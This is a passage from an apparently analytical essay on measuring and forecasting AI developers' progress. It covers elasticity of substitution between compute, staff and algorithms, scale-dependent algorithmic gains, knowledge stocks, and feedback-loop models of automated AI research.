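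Economists more often use the constant-elasticity-of-substitution function, which handles interaction with a single extra number:

$$F = \left(\sum_i w_i\,x_i^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = 1 - \frac{1}{\sigma}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the elasticity of substitution, or how easily one input can replace another. If the price of one input falls by 1 percent relative to another, a buyer minimizing cost raises the ratio of the first input to the second by about $\sigma$ percent. Inputs are substitutes when $\sigma$ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1. The function approaches the Cobb-Douglas product as $\sigma$ approaches 1, a weighted sum of the untransformed levels as $\sigma$ grows without limit, and a minimum, in which the scarcest input alone determines the result, as $\sigma$ approaches zero.

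With an elasticity of 0.5, $\rho$ is −1, and A's result is

$$F = \frac{1}{\dfrac{0.4}{8} + \dfrac{0.2}{2} + \dfrac{0.2}{4} + \dfrac{0.2}{2}} = \frac{1}{0.30} = 3.33.$$

If A gets ten times as many chips and nothing else, the first term in the denominator falls from 0.05 to 0.005 and the result rises to 3.92. Even an unlimited supply of chips could not raise it above 4, because the other three terms still add up to 0.25.

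| Function | Elasticity of substitution | A | A with ten times the chips | Increase | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of levels | infinite | 4.8 | 33.6 | 7.0-fold | 2.8 |
| Constant elasticity | 2 | 4.40 | 20.6 | 4.7-fold | 2.72 |
| Cobb-Douglas product | 1 | 4 | 10.05 | 2.5-fold | 2.64 |
| Constant elasticity | 0.5 | 3.33 | 3.92 | 1.2-fold | 2.50 |
| Strict minimum | 0 | 2 | 2 | none | 2 |

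A leads B in every row except the last, where they tie, so the elasticity hardly affects how these two developers rank. But it affects the prediction of how much A would gain from a huge order of chips more than any plausible change in the weights would.

The cross effect in this function is $1/\sigma$ times the product of the two inputs' marginal gains, divided by $F$. It is positive at every finite elasticity, so even inputs that economists call substitutes reinforce each other somewhat. In percentage terms, more of one input increases the gain from the other when $\sigma$ is below 1 and reduces it when $\sigma$ is above 1. At an elasticity of 0.5, one percent more chips raises A's result by 0.17 percent, and doubling A's staff increases that gain to 0.20 percent. At an elasticity of 2, doubling the staff reduces the gain from 0.54 to 0.51 percent.

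A more flexible function also makes the comparison between developers depend on the base chosen for each input. At an elasticity of 0.5, A's result is 33 percent higher than B's, but halving the base for chips cuts the lead to 9 percent. Only the Cobb-Douglas product keeps the ratio between two developers the same under any choice of base. The other functions need a meaningful base, such as a developer whose inputs are in reasonable balance.

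A single elasticity for all four inputs is also too crude, because chips and researchers may well be complements, while money can buy either one. A designer can nest the functions instead, for example by combining chips and talent into research effort and then combining research effort with algorithmic efficiency, with a different elasticity at each step. This requires evidence for each elasticity.

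### What laboratories buy when prices change

The most direct attempt to measure the elasticity between computing and staff comes from Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*. They assembled 27 firm-years (one firm in one year) from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They assumed that each firm chose the cheapest mix of research computing and staff for the research effort it wanted. Under the constant-elasticity function, this gives

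$$\ln\frac{K}{L} = \sigma \ln\frac{w}{r} + \text{constant},$$

where $K$ is research computing, $L$ the number of staff, $w$ the wage and $r$ the price of a unit of computing. If computing halves in price relative to wages and firms respond by using four times as much of it per employee, $\sigma$ is 2.

Their estimate was 2.58, which means computing and labour are strong substitutes. As computing became cheaper, the firms bought so much more of it that computing's share of their research spending rose. That share would have fallen if the two were complements.

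Whitfill and Wu then tried a version in which research depends on the number of experiments near the size of the largest training runs. They measured this number by dividing research computing by training computing. The estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra staff achieve nothing without extra experiments.

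A hypothetical case shows how the same history can produce both answers. Suppose computing falls to a tenth of its old price while wages stay flat, and a laboratory starts using 400 times as much research computing per employee. The elasticity is then $\ln 400/\ln 10$, or 2.6. Now suppose the laboratory's training runs also became 400 times larger. An experiment the size of a training run costs 40 times as much as before, but the laboratory still runs the same number per employee, so the elasticity calculated from these experiments is zero.

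Each version has some support. Whitfill and Wu consider the data for raw computing better. But controlling for the size of training runs completely changed the estimate, which should not have happened if raw computing were the right input.

The frontier-experiments estimate has a more serious problem. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they set it at one third of training computing for every firm and year, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. The number of frontier-sized experiments is therefore the same throughout the data. Training computing also appears on both sides of the equation, once as a control and once inside the estimate of research computing. This almost guarantees a close fit, so it means very little that the regression explains 98 percent of the variation. Whitfill and Wu warn that this estimate could be "badly wrong" if the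 ratio has changed over time.

The ratio itself is doubtful. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used nine times as much computing on experiments as on final training runs in the same year. That is 27 times the ratio of one third, probably in part because the two sources define training differently.

Other data are also rough. The headcounts include sales and support staff, many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites, and Whitfill and Wu had to guess which chips each firm was using. They report qualitatively similar results from every alternative they tried, including one restricted to DeepMind, which has the best wage data. But changing how they calculated the price of computing lowered the baseline estimate from 2.58 to 0.89. Because 0.89 is below 1, it implies that the inputs are mild complements rather than substitutes.

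Whitfill and Wu also co-wrote the 2026 paper by Cunningham and colleagues, which calls the findings inconclusive. The Cobb-Douglas value of 1 is only a compromise between the two main estimates. A designer who uses it should also publish results for elasticities of 0.5 and 2. For A's tenfold increase in chips, those results range from a gain of 18 percent to a nearly fivefold gain.

### Algorithms that need scale

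The evidence for synergy is stronger for computing and algorithmic efficiency. An earlier study estimated that better algorithms made language model pretraining 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. To see where this gain came from, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small models with and without the main innovations of the period. At small scale, the innovations they tested produced less than a tenfold gain in total. Adding published estimates for innovations they did not test brought the total to less than a hundredfold.

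Most of the missing gain appears only at larger scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, replaced the LSTM, an older design that reads text one piece at a time. Gundlach and colleagues' LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern transformer to reach an easy target for prediction error, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one.

Scaling laws explain the difference. Suppose that excess loss falls as $a_o C^{-\alpha_o}$ for the old design and $a_n C^{-\alpha_n}$ for the new one. Setting the two losses equal gives the compute $C_o$ that the old design needs to match the new design at compute $C_n$, and dividing by $C_n$ gives the gain in efficiency:

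$$\frac{C_o}{C_n} = k\,C_n^{\,\alpha_n/\alpha_o - 1},$$

where $k$ is a constant. If the two exponents are equal, the gain is the same at every scale. If the new design has the larger exponent, its advantage grows with compute. With an exponent 20 percent larger, for example, the gain rises by 58 percent for each tenfold increase in compute.

Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate to the training budgets of 2023 and account for an efficiency gain of about 3,360-fold. The switch from the LSTM to an early transformer contributes a factor of 352, a later correction to the balance between model size and training data contributes 3.7, and innovations that work equally well at any scale contribute 2.6. The first two factors depend on scale, and together they make up 88 percent of the gain in logarithmic terms.

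The extrapolation is long, since their largest model had 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They also acknowledge that more careful tuning might have improved the LSTM. Still, the scale-dependent share remained a majority when they raised or lowered the difference between the exponents by 25 percent.

They also found that the algorithms interact, but in the opposite direction. Multiplying the separate gains from each innovation predicts a 21.7-fold improvement at small scale, but together the innovations gave only a 7.9-fold improvement. Some of them evidently solve the same problems, so an analyst who multiplies published gains will overestimate total efficiency.

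All this is awkward for an index that gives each developer one figure for efficiency. An algorithm can be worth more to A than to B simply because A has more chips. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case by comparing two formulas for capability:

$$C = E \cdot T \qquad \text{and} \qquad C = \min(E, T)\cdot T,$$

where $E$ is algorithmic efficiency and $T$ is training compute. The formula on the left is ordinary effective compute. In the one on the right, better algorithms help only if there is enough compute to use them.

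If each developer's chips stand for its training compute, both formulas give A an effective compute of 16. The formula with the minimum gives B only 4 instead of 8, because B has only enough compute to use half of its algorithmic advantage. Under that formula, doubling B's chips would quadruple its capability instead of doubling it.

Because of scale dependence, measured growth in efficiency also depends on the reference model. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts transformers, which activate only part of the model for each piece of text. If each one is trained with more compute than the last, efficiency grows by about 63 percent a year relative to LSTMs. It doesn't grow relative to ordinary transformers, because the new design is about twice as efficient as they are at every scale. An index with an old reference model can therefore show rapid algorithmic progress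 when current algorithms have stopped improving.

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, sorted innovations by whether they need large amounts of compute. Compute-independent advances help about equally at low and high compute, while compute-dependent ones help a lot at high compute but help little, or even do harm, at low compute. Using results from the original transformer paper, they estimated that the transformer cut the compute needed for translation by a factor of 20 to 50, and they classified it as compute-dependent. In their own experiments, three compute-independent methods together gave a gain of up to 3.5-fold.

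Those experiments support only half of the classification. The compute-dependent methods made the smaller models worse and roughly matched the baseline in the larger ones. Sanderson and colleagues did not reach a scale at which these methods clearly helped, so the evidence for the methods' large benefits comes from other researchers' publications. The two groups also disagree about mixture of experts, which Sanderson and colleagues classify as compute-dependent with a gain of about sevenfold, while Gundlach and colleagues use a twofold gain at every scale.

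*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson 2025), a newsletter article by one of Sanderson's co-workers, attributes perhaps 99 percent of historical gains to compute-dependent advances and calls hardware and algorithms complements. But it adds that nearly all the compute-dependent advances the group found were the transformer and some of its derivatives. Gundlach and colleagues' result also depends mostly on the transformer, so the case for strong synergy between chips and algorithms comes largely from one 2017 invention. Neither group tested the methods developers now use after pretraining, such as reinforcement learning.

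### Capability and efficiency

AI systems now do part of the research themselves, so it matters how their abilities combine with those of human staff. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) divides research into many tasks. Capability is the share of these tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is the research output per unit of computing on the tasks it can do.

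Let $\alpha$ be the share of tasks that AI can do, $L$ the human workforce, and $X$ the automated workforce, measured in human equivalents. As long as $\alpha$ is no larger than $X/(L+X)$, research effort is

$$R = \left[\alpha^{1/\sigma} X^{\rho} + (1-\alpha)^{1/\sigma} L^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}.$$

At higher values of $\alpha$, it is $L + X$. Tadepalli sets $\sigma$ at 0.61, which makes the tasks complements. The table applies the formula to four cases, with the effort of the human workforce alone equal to 1.

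| | Automated workforce equal to the human one | Automated workforce 100 times as large |
|---|---|---|
| AI can do half of the tasks | 2 | 5.5 |
| AI can do 90 percent of the tasks | 2 | 68 |

With a small automated workforce, extending AI to more tasks adds nothing, because the same computing power is divided among more tasks. If AI can do only half of the tasks, making the workforce 100 times larger less than triples research effort, because humans still have to do the rest. Both changes together multiply research effort by 34. Tadepalli concludes that the slower of the two kinds of progress eventually determines the overall pace, and that efficiency is the more likely bottleneck. Efficiency was slower in 80 percent of simulations with different assumptions.

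Tadepalli took the elasticity of 0.61 from *GATE*, the economic model of AI automation, and not from observations of research. The elasticity strongly affects how large the gain can be. With half of the tasks automated, even an unlimited AI workforce could multiply research effort only 5.9-fold at 0.61, compared with twofold at zero and about 59-fold at 0.83, the two ends of Tadepalli's range. Yet learning the true elasticity would remove only 2 percent of the uncertainty about whether the acceleration could sustain itself, mainly because the condition on efficiency doesn't depend on the elasticity. The model also covers only the computing that runs automated researchers, not the computing that their experiments would need.

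### Would scarce compute stall automated research?

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that once AI systems match experts at today's running costs, one frontier developer's computing power could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. Such companies now employ thousands, so research labour could grow a thousandfold or more while the computing power available for experiments stayed the same.

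Researchers at Epoch AI have argued that progress would then soon be limited by a shortage of computing power. They cited an estimate of 0.7 for the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing, and wrote that an equally low elasticity in AI research would end the acceleration before efficiency had improved tenfold. Tom Davidson set out this objection and replied to it in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025).

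With computing fixed and unlimited labour, the constant-elasticity function has a ceiling whenever $\sigma$ is below 1. If $s$ is the elasticity of progress with respect to computing at the start, progress can never exceed

$$s^{1/\rho}$$

times its present speed. Davidson assumes that $s$ is one half. The table shows this ceiling and the speed that a thousandfold increase in labour would produce.

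| Elasticity of substitution | $\rho$ | Speed with 1,000 times the labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | −0.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 10.4 | 32 |
| 0.91 | −0.1 | 17.6 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 0 | 31.6 | none |

The ceiling also depends on the starting share $s$. If $s$ is two thirds, as training budgets suggest, the ceiling at an elasticity of 0.71 falls from 5.7 to 2.8. If $s$ is one third, the ceiling rises to 15.6.

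Davidson doubts that elasticities from manufacturing apply to AI research. Most studies measure short-run changes, but firms can reorganise around a new mix of inputs if they have more time. Long-run estimates are closer to 1, and fast AI systems might reorganise research within weeks. The ratio of labour to capital in these studies also varied by only about a factor of two, so applying them to a thousandfold change is a huge extrapolation. They also measure the effect of having more workers, but not smarter ones. In a survey that Davidson cites, the median guess of eight AI researchers was that progress would be six times faster if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one.

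Davidson also argues that the ceilings are too low. A limit below ten times today's speed seems implausible, because unlimited expert labour could design better experiments, stop failing ones early and optimise every piece of software. This is a judgement, and Davidson concedes that a sceptic could accept a low ceiling. The Forethought essay concludes that $\rho$ is likely between −0.2 and 0, and gives a 10 to 40 percent chance that effective training compute could grow at least 100,000-fold within a year without more hardware.

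According to Davidson, values within this range give similar predictions until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. But in the table, a 1,000-fold increase already makes progress 10 times as fast at one end of the range and 32 times as fast at the other.

The central disagreement is about whether better algorithms let laboratories run more of the experiments that matter. Davidson points out that better algorithms reduce the computing each experiment needs, so a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips can run more of them each year. A sceptic can answer that only experiments near the size of the largest training runs count, and that better algorithms don't increase the number of those, because developers use the same efficiency gains to train larger models. Davidson replies that training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI computing. The number of near-frontier experiments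 the world could run has therefore fallen over the past decade, yet algorithmic progress has not slowed.

Josephson responds that "small" experiments have grown as well. A test on dozens or hundreds of H100 chips is small compared with training GPT-4, but it uses far more computing power than researchers had a few years ago. Such mid-sized tests may be just large enough to show which methods work at scale. If so, progress stayed fast because experimental computing kept growing, and the last decade is weak evidence of what would happen if that growth stopped.

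Gundlach and colleagues ran experiments that support both sides. They warn that an innovation can look modest in small tests and show its value only at scale, so a limit on computing would also make such innovations harder to find. But they detected the transformer's steeper improvement using models of at most 29 million parameters, helped by already knowing which design was better. A laboratory might also identify a major advance with little computing by comparing how quickly two designs improve with scale, instead of their results at one size.

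Chan and colleagues, who include Davidson, describe the evidence on computing as mixed in their 2026 paper. The limited data suggest that software alone could not produce an explosive acceleration if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. They say nobody knows whether experiments have to grow this way. Small experiments may reveal little about much larger models, but researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small ones. This position is more cautious than the 2025 essay's and fits the data better.

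Cunningham and colleagues suggest that laboratories could test whether labour and computing reinforce each other by giving research teams random amounts of each. This would be expensive, though AI agents could replace some of the human labour. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both.

Doubling the number of researchers is probably too small a change for the survey to work. If computing and labour start with equal shares, doubling would raise progress by 33 percent at an elasticity of 0.5, 41 percent at 1 and 46 percent at 2. Few managers could tell these increases apart. Ten times the researchers would multiply progress by 1.8, 3.2 and 4.3 respectively, which are different enough for a manager's guess to be informative.

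## Does it matter how the inputs were built up?

The four-input index depends only on how much of each input a developer has now. Two developers with the same chips, staff, money and algorithms get the same score, even if one has had them for years and the other acquired them last week.

Suppose two chip buyers each employ 4 units of talent for three years. The early buyer has 4 units of chips throughout, while the late buyer has 1 unit for the first two years and 4 in the third. Each year's research equals the square root of the product of chips and talent.

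| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Total research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early buyer: chips | 4 | 4 | 4 | |
| Early buyer: research | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| Late buyer: chips | 1 | 1 | 4 | |
| Late buyer: research | 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 |

In year 3, an index of chips and talent ranks the two developers equal, although the early buyer has done 50 percent more research. Adding algorithmic efficiency to the index captures part of this difference. If efficiency is proportional to the total research a developer has done, the early buyer's efficiency is 1.5 times as high, which puts it 0.12 points ahead when efficiency has a weight of 0.2.

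That gap in points shrinks over time even if the late buyer never catches up. If both developers do 4 units of research a year, their totals are 16 and 12 after one more year, and 52 and 48 after ten. The gap falls to 0.08 and then to 0.02, but the late buyer is still one year of research behind. Efficiency also doesn't measure other things that take years to build, such as a customer base or a team used to working together.

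How inputs were built up matters less when they grow quickly. If a developer's research has tripled every year, two thirds of its total comes from the last year. A rival that did half as much research in every earlier year, but the same amount in the last year, has a total only 17 percent lower. A late start therefore sets a developer back less during rapid growth than in the example, where the early buyer's inputs never grew.

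### Stocks that wear out

The simplest way to give an index a memory is to replace an input with an accumulated stock that loses some of its value each year:

$$S_t = (1-\delta)\,S_{t-1} + R_t.$$

Here $S_t$ is the stock at the end of year $t$, $R_t$ is what the developer added that year, and $\delta$ is the rate of depreciation. The stock is the plain total of 12 or 8 when $\delta$ is 0, and includes only what was added in the past year when $\delta$ is 1.

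*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) uses the standard assumption that knowledge from research depreciates by 15 percent a year as its central estimate. At that rate, the early buyer ends year 3 with 10.3 units and the late buyer with 7.1. If they then do equal amounts of research, the gap halves in a little over four years.

Depreciation also makes the order of the inputs matter. A developer whose chip input is 1, 4 and 4 over three years does 10 units of research in total, and so does one whose chip input is 4, 1 and 4. After depreciation, the first has 8.8 units left and the second has 8.6, because more of the first developer's research is recent.

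Knowledge about AI may not depreciate at the usual rate. A better algorithm can make an older one obsolete long before anything wears out. Transformers replaced LSTMs within a few years, and much of what researchers knew about tuning LSTMs presumably lost its value. A single depreciation rate can't describe such sudden losses, so a designer who uses one should show results for several rates.

### Memory by accident

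An index can also depend on the past unintentionally. Some designers calculate each year's growth as a weighted average of the inputs' growth, as in the spending-weighted measure of research effort, and then add up the years. The total depends only on where the inputs started and ended if the weights stay fixed, but it can also depend on how the inputs changed in between if the weights vary from year to year.

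If two developers both quadruple their chips and staff over two years, their scores can differ depending on which input they expand first. Suppose each doubling of an input adds that input's weight to the score, and the weight on chips is 0.5 in the first year and 0.8 in the second, with the rest on talent. A developer that quadruples its chips in the first year and its staff in the second gains $0.5 \times 2 + 0.2 \times 2 = 1.4$ points. One that does the reverse gains $0.5 \times 2 + 0.8 \times 2 = 2.6$. With any fixed pair of weights, both would have gained 2.0. The score can also change when a developer ends up where it began. If it doubles its chips in a year when their weight is 0.6, then halves them in a year when the weight is 0.4, it gains 0.2 points.

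Changing weights are harmless if they change only because the inputs did. Suppose research effort $R$ is a definite function of the inputs and each weight is the elasticity $\varepsilon_i$ at the current mix. Then

$$d\ln R = \sum_i \varepsilon_i\, d\ln x_i,$$

and the small gains along any route add up to the same change in $R$. The drift comes from weights that move for other reasons, such as a new research method, a contract at an old price or an error in the budget data. All of these are likely in AI at present. Anyone who publishes a chained index should therefore publish a version with fixed weights beside it, so that readers can see how much of the growth comes from the weights.

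### New ideas from old ones

A plain total treats every unit of research as equally productive, however much a developer already knows. Most forecasting models instead use a law that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995:

$$\dot A = R^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}.$$

$A$ is algorithmic efficiency, $\dot A$ is its rate of increase, and $R$ is research effort. The exponent $\lambda$ represents crowding. If it is 0.5, a laboratory has to quadruple its effort to double its rate of progress, because many of the extra researchers repeat one another's work. The exponent $\beta$ represents how quickly ideas get harder to find. The percentage growth of efficiency is $R^{\lambda}A^{-\beta}$, so if $\beta$ is 0.5, a laboratory with four times the efficiency gets half the growth rate from the same effort.

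Multiplying both sides by $\beta A^{\beta-1}$ turns the left side into the rate of change of $A^{\beta}$. Adding up over time then gives

$$A_t^{\beta} = A_0^{\beta} + \beta \int_0^t R^{\lambda}\,ds.$$

Efficiency therefore depends on total past effort, adjusted for crowding, but not on the order in which it occurred. The table shows this for the two buyers, with a starting efficiency of 1 and no crowding ($\lambda = 1$).

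| $\beta$ | Early buyer's efficiency | Late buyer's efficiency | Ratio | Gap in points at a weight of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49 | 25 | 1.96 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 13 | 9 | 1.44 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 5 | 4.1 | 1.21 | 0.06 |

When $\beta$ is 1, the law reduces to the plain total. At lower values, old ideas help produce new ones, so an early start is worth more. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) puts $\beta$ between 0.3 and 1, but describes its parameter values as basically educated guesses. If those values are about right, a plain total understates the advantage of starting early.

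Because of crowding, catching up quickly takes more research than building up the same total gradually. When $\lambda$ is 0.5, a developer that does 2 units of research a year for three years adds $3\sqrt{2}$, or 4.2, to the total. One that waits and does all 6 units in the third year adds $\sqrt{6}$, or 2.4.

If research effort keeps growing at a rate $g_R$, the growth of efficiency settles at

$$g_A = \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\, g_R.$$

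Growth faster than this rate would slow down, because ideas would get harder to find more quickly than effort grew, and slower growth would speed up for the opposite reason. With effort tripling each year and no crowding, half of any deviation from this rate disappears in about eight months. The effect of a developer's past on its growth rate therefore fades much sooner than the effect on its level of efficiency.

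### When AI speeds up its own improvement

So far we have treated research effort as something a developer buys. But AI models also do research, so this year's gain in algorithmic efficiency can make models more capable, which adds to next year's research effort and improves algorithms further. Cunningham and colleagues call this the core feedback loop.

They speak of a self-sustaining acceleration when the growth rate of efficiency rises as efficiency rises, with human labour, chips and other outside inputs held fixed. The condition for it is

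$$\frac{g_A}{g_R}\cdot \varepsilon_{R,C}\cdot \varepsilon_{C,A} > 1.$$

The fraction is the return to research, or how fast efficiency has grown compared with effort. The other two terms are elasticities, which measure how strongly research effort responds to capability and how strongly capability responds to efficiency. If the product of the three terms is below 1, each round of improvement yields a smaller one, and progress slows unless somebody adds more inputs. At exactly 1, growth continues at a constant rate, and above 1 it speeds up.

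Cunningham and colleagues set the return to research at 1 because they assume efficiency and effort have both tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and calculate from Epoch AI's data that the ECI rises about 6.5 points when training compute grows by a factor of $e$ (about 2.72). Gaining one point therefore takes about a sixth more effective compute. For the loop to sustain itself, a model that scores one point higher must make research about 15 percent more productive, since $1/6.5$ is about 0.15.

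The actual gain is estimated at about 9 percent per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, nobody had clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff more recently reported a fourfold gain from using Claude, and the sixteenth root of 4 is 1.09. Meeting the threshold would have taken a roughly tenfold gain over those 16 points.

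The fourfold figure is very likely too high, and research needs more than labour, so the true average is probably below 9 percent. But that average covers a year or more in which the use of AI in research grew from a little to a great deal. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is rising, and do not rule out that it will pass the threshold soon.

The threshold is uncertain too. If efficiency grew tenfold a year, as Epoch AI guesses, the return to research would double and the threshold would fall to about 7 percent, less than the estimated gain. But with training compute growing 4.3-fold a year, tenfold efficiency growth would imply that the ECI rises by 24 points a year, while the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates the current rise at 15. Lowering the figure of 6.5 until the implied rise matches that estimate brings the threshold back up to about 12 percent.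 The loop was therefore probably too weak to sustain itself over this period on either estimate of efficiency.

An acceleration could also be real but brief. Suppose training consists of two processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI is good at improving only one of them. Even if AI reduced that process's compute use to zero, the other would use as much as before, so total efficiency could at most double. Cunningham and colleagues expect such growth spurts because AI is likely to help most where researchers can check results easily.

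Another difficulty is that the loop needs ever more researchers working at the same time. Under Jones's law, a laboratory can reach any speed by adding enough effort, despite crowding. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, finds this implausible. Engineers at a robot factory can't double its productivity in ten minutes, however many of them there are, because they have to find, build and test each improvement, and some tests can't start until others finish.

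Trammell therefore limits effective research effort to the effort available or the amount that current tools can divide up and coordinate, whichever is smaller. The ceiling set by tools depends on past work, since laboratories raise it by developing better ones, such as Anthropic's software for running teams of AI agents. If the ceiling rises as fast as the number of automated researchers, the usual condition still holds. If it rises more slowly than that but faster than technology in general, progress still explodes, but later. If it rises just fast enough to support steady growth, automation may raise the growth rate without causing endless acceleration.

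Hardly anyone has studied how fast the ceiling rises. Trammell suggests giving the same research problem to larger and larger groups of AI agents for a fixed period, to find the group size at which extra agents mostly duplicate work.

Revenue creates another feedback loop, because more capable models earn more money, which pays for more chips, which train more capable models. The AI Futures Project finds that the leading AI company's annual revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 ECI points, or by about a sixth per point. Each point also takes about a sixth more effective compute. If prices stay constant and spending on training grows in proportion to revenue, each point would bring in about enough money to pay for the next.

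These two rough figures happen to match, but that doesn't establish that the loop is that strong. Revenue also depends on how many chips a company sets aside for customers and on its profit margins. Cunningham and colleagues note that investors still finance most of the laboratories' spending, so for now the loop runs largely through investors' expectations. They leave estimating its strength to future work because that would require estimates of five more elasticities.

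### What happens when chips slow down

A static index is misleading when growth in one input slows. Suppose all four inputs double every year, so that the index rises by 1 point a year, and then the growth rate of chips halves. A forecaster who assumes the other three inputs keep doubling predicts a rise of 0.8 points a year, a slowdown of one fifth. But laboratories use chips for experiments, so algorithmic efficiency should also improve more slowly.

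Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, work out the consequence for METR's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. They assume that the time horizon depends on effective compute, and that algorithms follow Jones's law with experimental compute as the only input. If training and experiments take constant shares of total research compute, then

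$$g_{\text{horizon}} = \gamma\left(1+\frac{\lambda}{\beta}\right) g_{\text{compute}},$$

where $\gamma$ is the elasticity of the time horizon to training compute. The 1 in the brackets is the direct effect of larger training runs, and $\lambda/\beta$ is the effect of the better algorithms that extra experiments produce. Both are proportional to compute growth, so halving compute growth halves the growth of the time horizon.

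Adding researchers as a second input hardly changes the result. Using estimates for OpenAI, whose staff grew 1.6-fold a year, Whitfill and colleagues find that halving compute growth would reduce time-horizon growth by about 45 percent instead of 50. The slowdown wouldn't be immediate, because efficiency growth takes time to settle at its new rate. If compute growth fell from fourfold to twofold a year, about half of the adjustment in efficiency growth would happen in the first year.

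The formula holds only if $\gamma$ is constant. Whitfill and colleagues checked this with two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in size but share the same algorithms. A single slope explained about 91 percent of the variation in time horizon within each model family and benchmark, and 95 percent after a correction for models trained on too much or too little data for their size. The slope was 0.454, so doubling the compute lengthens the time horizon by 37 percent. The largest models fell somewhat below the fitted line. Whitfill and colleagues inferred the time horizon of most of the models from other benchmarks.

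They then applied OpenAI's own projection, in which its compute grows more slowly from about 2028. Under this projection, models reach a time horizon of one month in 2033, rather than in 2029 as the past trend suggests. At an 80 percent success rate, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress toward them falls in the period of slower compute growth. If the slope declines at higher levels of compute, as results from the largest models tentatively suggest, a time horizon of one week is delayed by seven years instead of two.

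Those dates rest on data and spending plans from 2025, and progress has since sped up on most of the measures Epoch AI follows. The proportional result is more useful, but it depends on an assumption that many researchers reject. Whitfill and colleagues leave automated researchers out of the law for algorithms, which rules out an acceleration driven by software alone. If AI labour can replace experiments, a shortage of chips would slow progress by less than half, though probably still by more than the fifth that the static index implies.

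### Forecasting models that keep track of history

Forecasters combine these mechanisms in simulations that update every input at each step. Cunningham and colleagues count Tom Davidson's 2023 compute-centric model among the early formal ones. It divides AI research into many tasks and has AI take over more of them as effective compute grows, which speeds up further research. *GATE* added the wider economy in 2025. In its model, investment buys compute and research, AI automates work, and part of the extra output is reinvested in AI. Scaling up compute and other capital also carries adjustment costs, so reaching a given level quickly costs more than reaching it gradually.

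The AI Futures Model, which the AI Futures Project published in December 2025, follows a single leading developer in more detail. Its main milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so good at programming that the company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The model then simulates the automation of research taste, the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved the median date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028.

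The original version estimated the capability needed for the Automated Coder milestone by extrapolating METR's time horizon. METR objects that the result depends too heavily on one of the model's 33 parameters, which determines whether each doubling of the time horizon gets easier than the last. Changing that parameter could move the milestone's predicted date from 2028 to 2049.

A later update adds two alternatives, revenue and coding uplift, which is how many times faster engineers work with AI. The AI Futures Project prefers uplift because it is easier to say what level would correspond to an Automated Coder. Kokotajlo estimates that uplift is now 2, that the amount above 1 doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. The amount above 1 therefore has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months.

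All three methods gave similar dates. This is mildly reassuring, but the forecasters chose the parameters for each method themselves, and they acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favoured values that confirmed their views.

The update also adds a delay missing from the earlier version, which let a discovery improve the company's AI at once. In reality, the company must first train a new model. Simulating the training runs makes the later stages slower and very fast takeoffs less likely. This matters for an index because two developers with equally good algorithms can have models of different quality if one has finished its training run and the other has just started.

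METR's own model keeps the feedback but cuts the number of parameters to eight. With $K$ for compute and $L$ for human labour, its law of motion is

$$\dot A = \left(\frac{L}{1-f}\right)^{\alpha} K^{\zeta} A^{1-\beta}.$$

Here $f$ is the share of research tasks that AI can do, which rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows. Humans concentrate on the remaining tasks, so when AI can do half of them all, each remaining task gets twice as much human labour. If $f$ then rises from 50 to 90 percent, labour per remaining task grows another fivefold. With $\alpha$ at 0.25, which is within METR's range, that fivefold increase speeds up research by only 50 percent.

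Even so, AI can do 99 percent of the tasks by late 2032 in the median simulation, and research output reaches 300 to 3,000 times its starting level by 2035 in most simulations. The 99 percent date depends mainly on $\beta$ and on how much extra effective compute it takes to automate more tasks. The relative weight of labour and compute makes little difference because both grow rapidly in the simulations, but it could reverse the ranking in a static comparison of A and B.

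METR would like to test the model on pre-2026 data but considers this probably infeasible, because AI automated very little research before 2025. Nobody can yet check the most important part of these models against a long record. Their advantage over a static index is that forecasters have to state their assumptions about delays and feedback, and can change them one at a time.

### Do leads grow or close?

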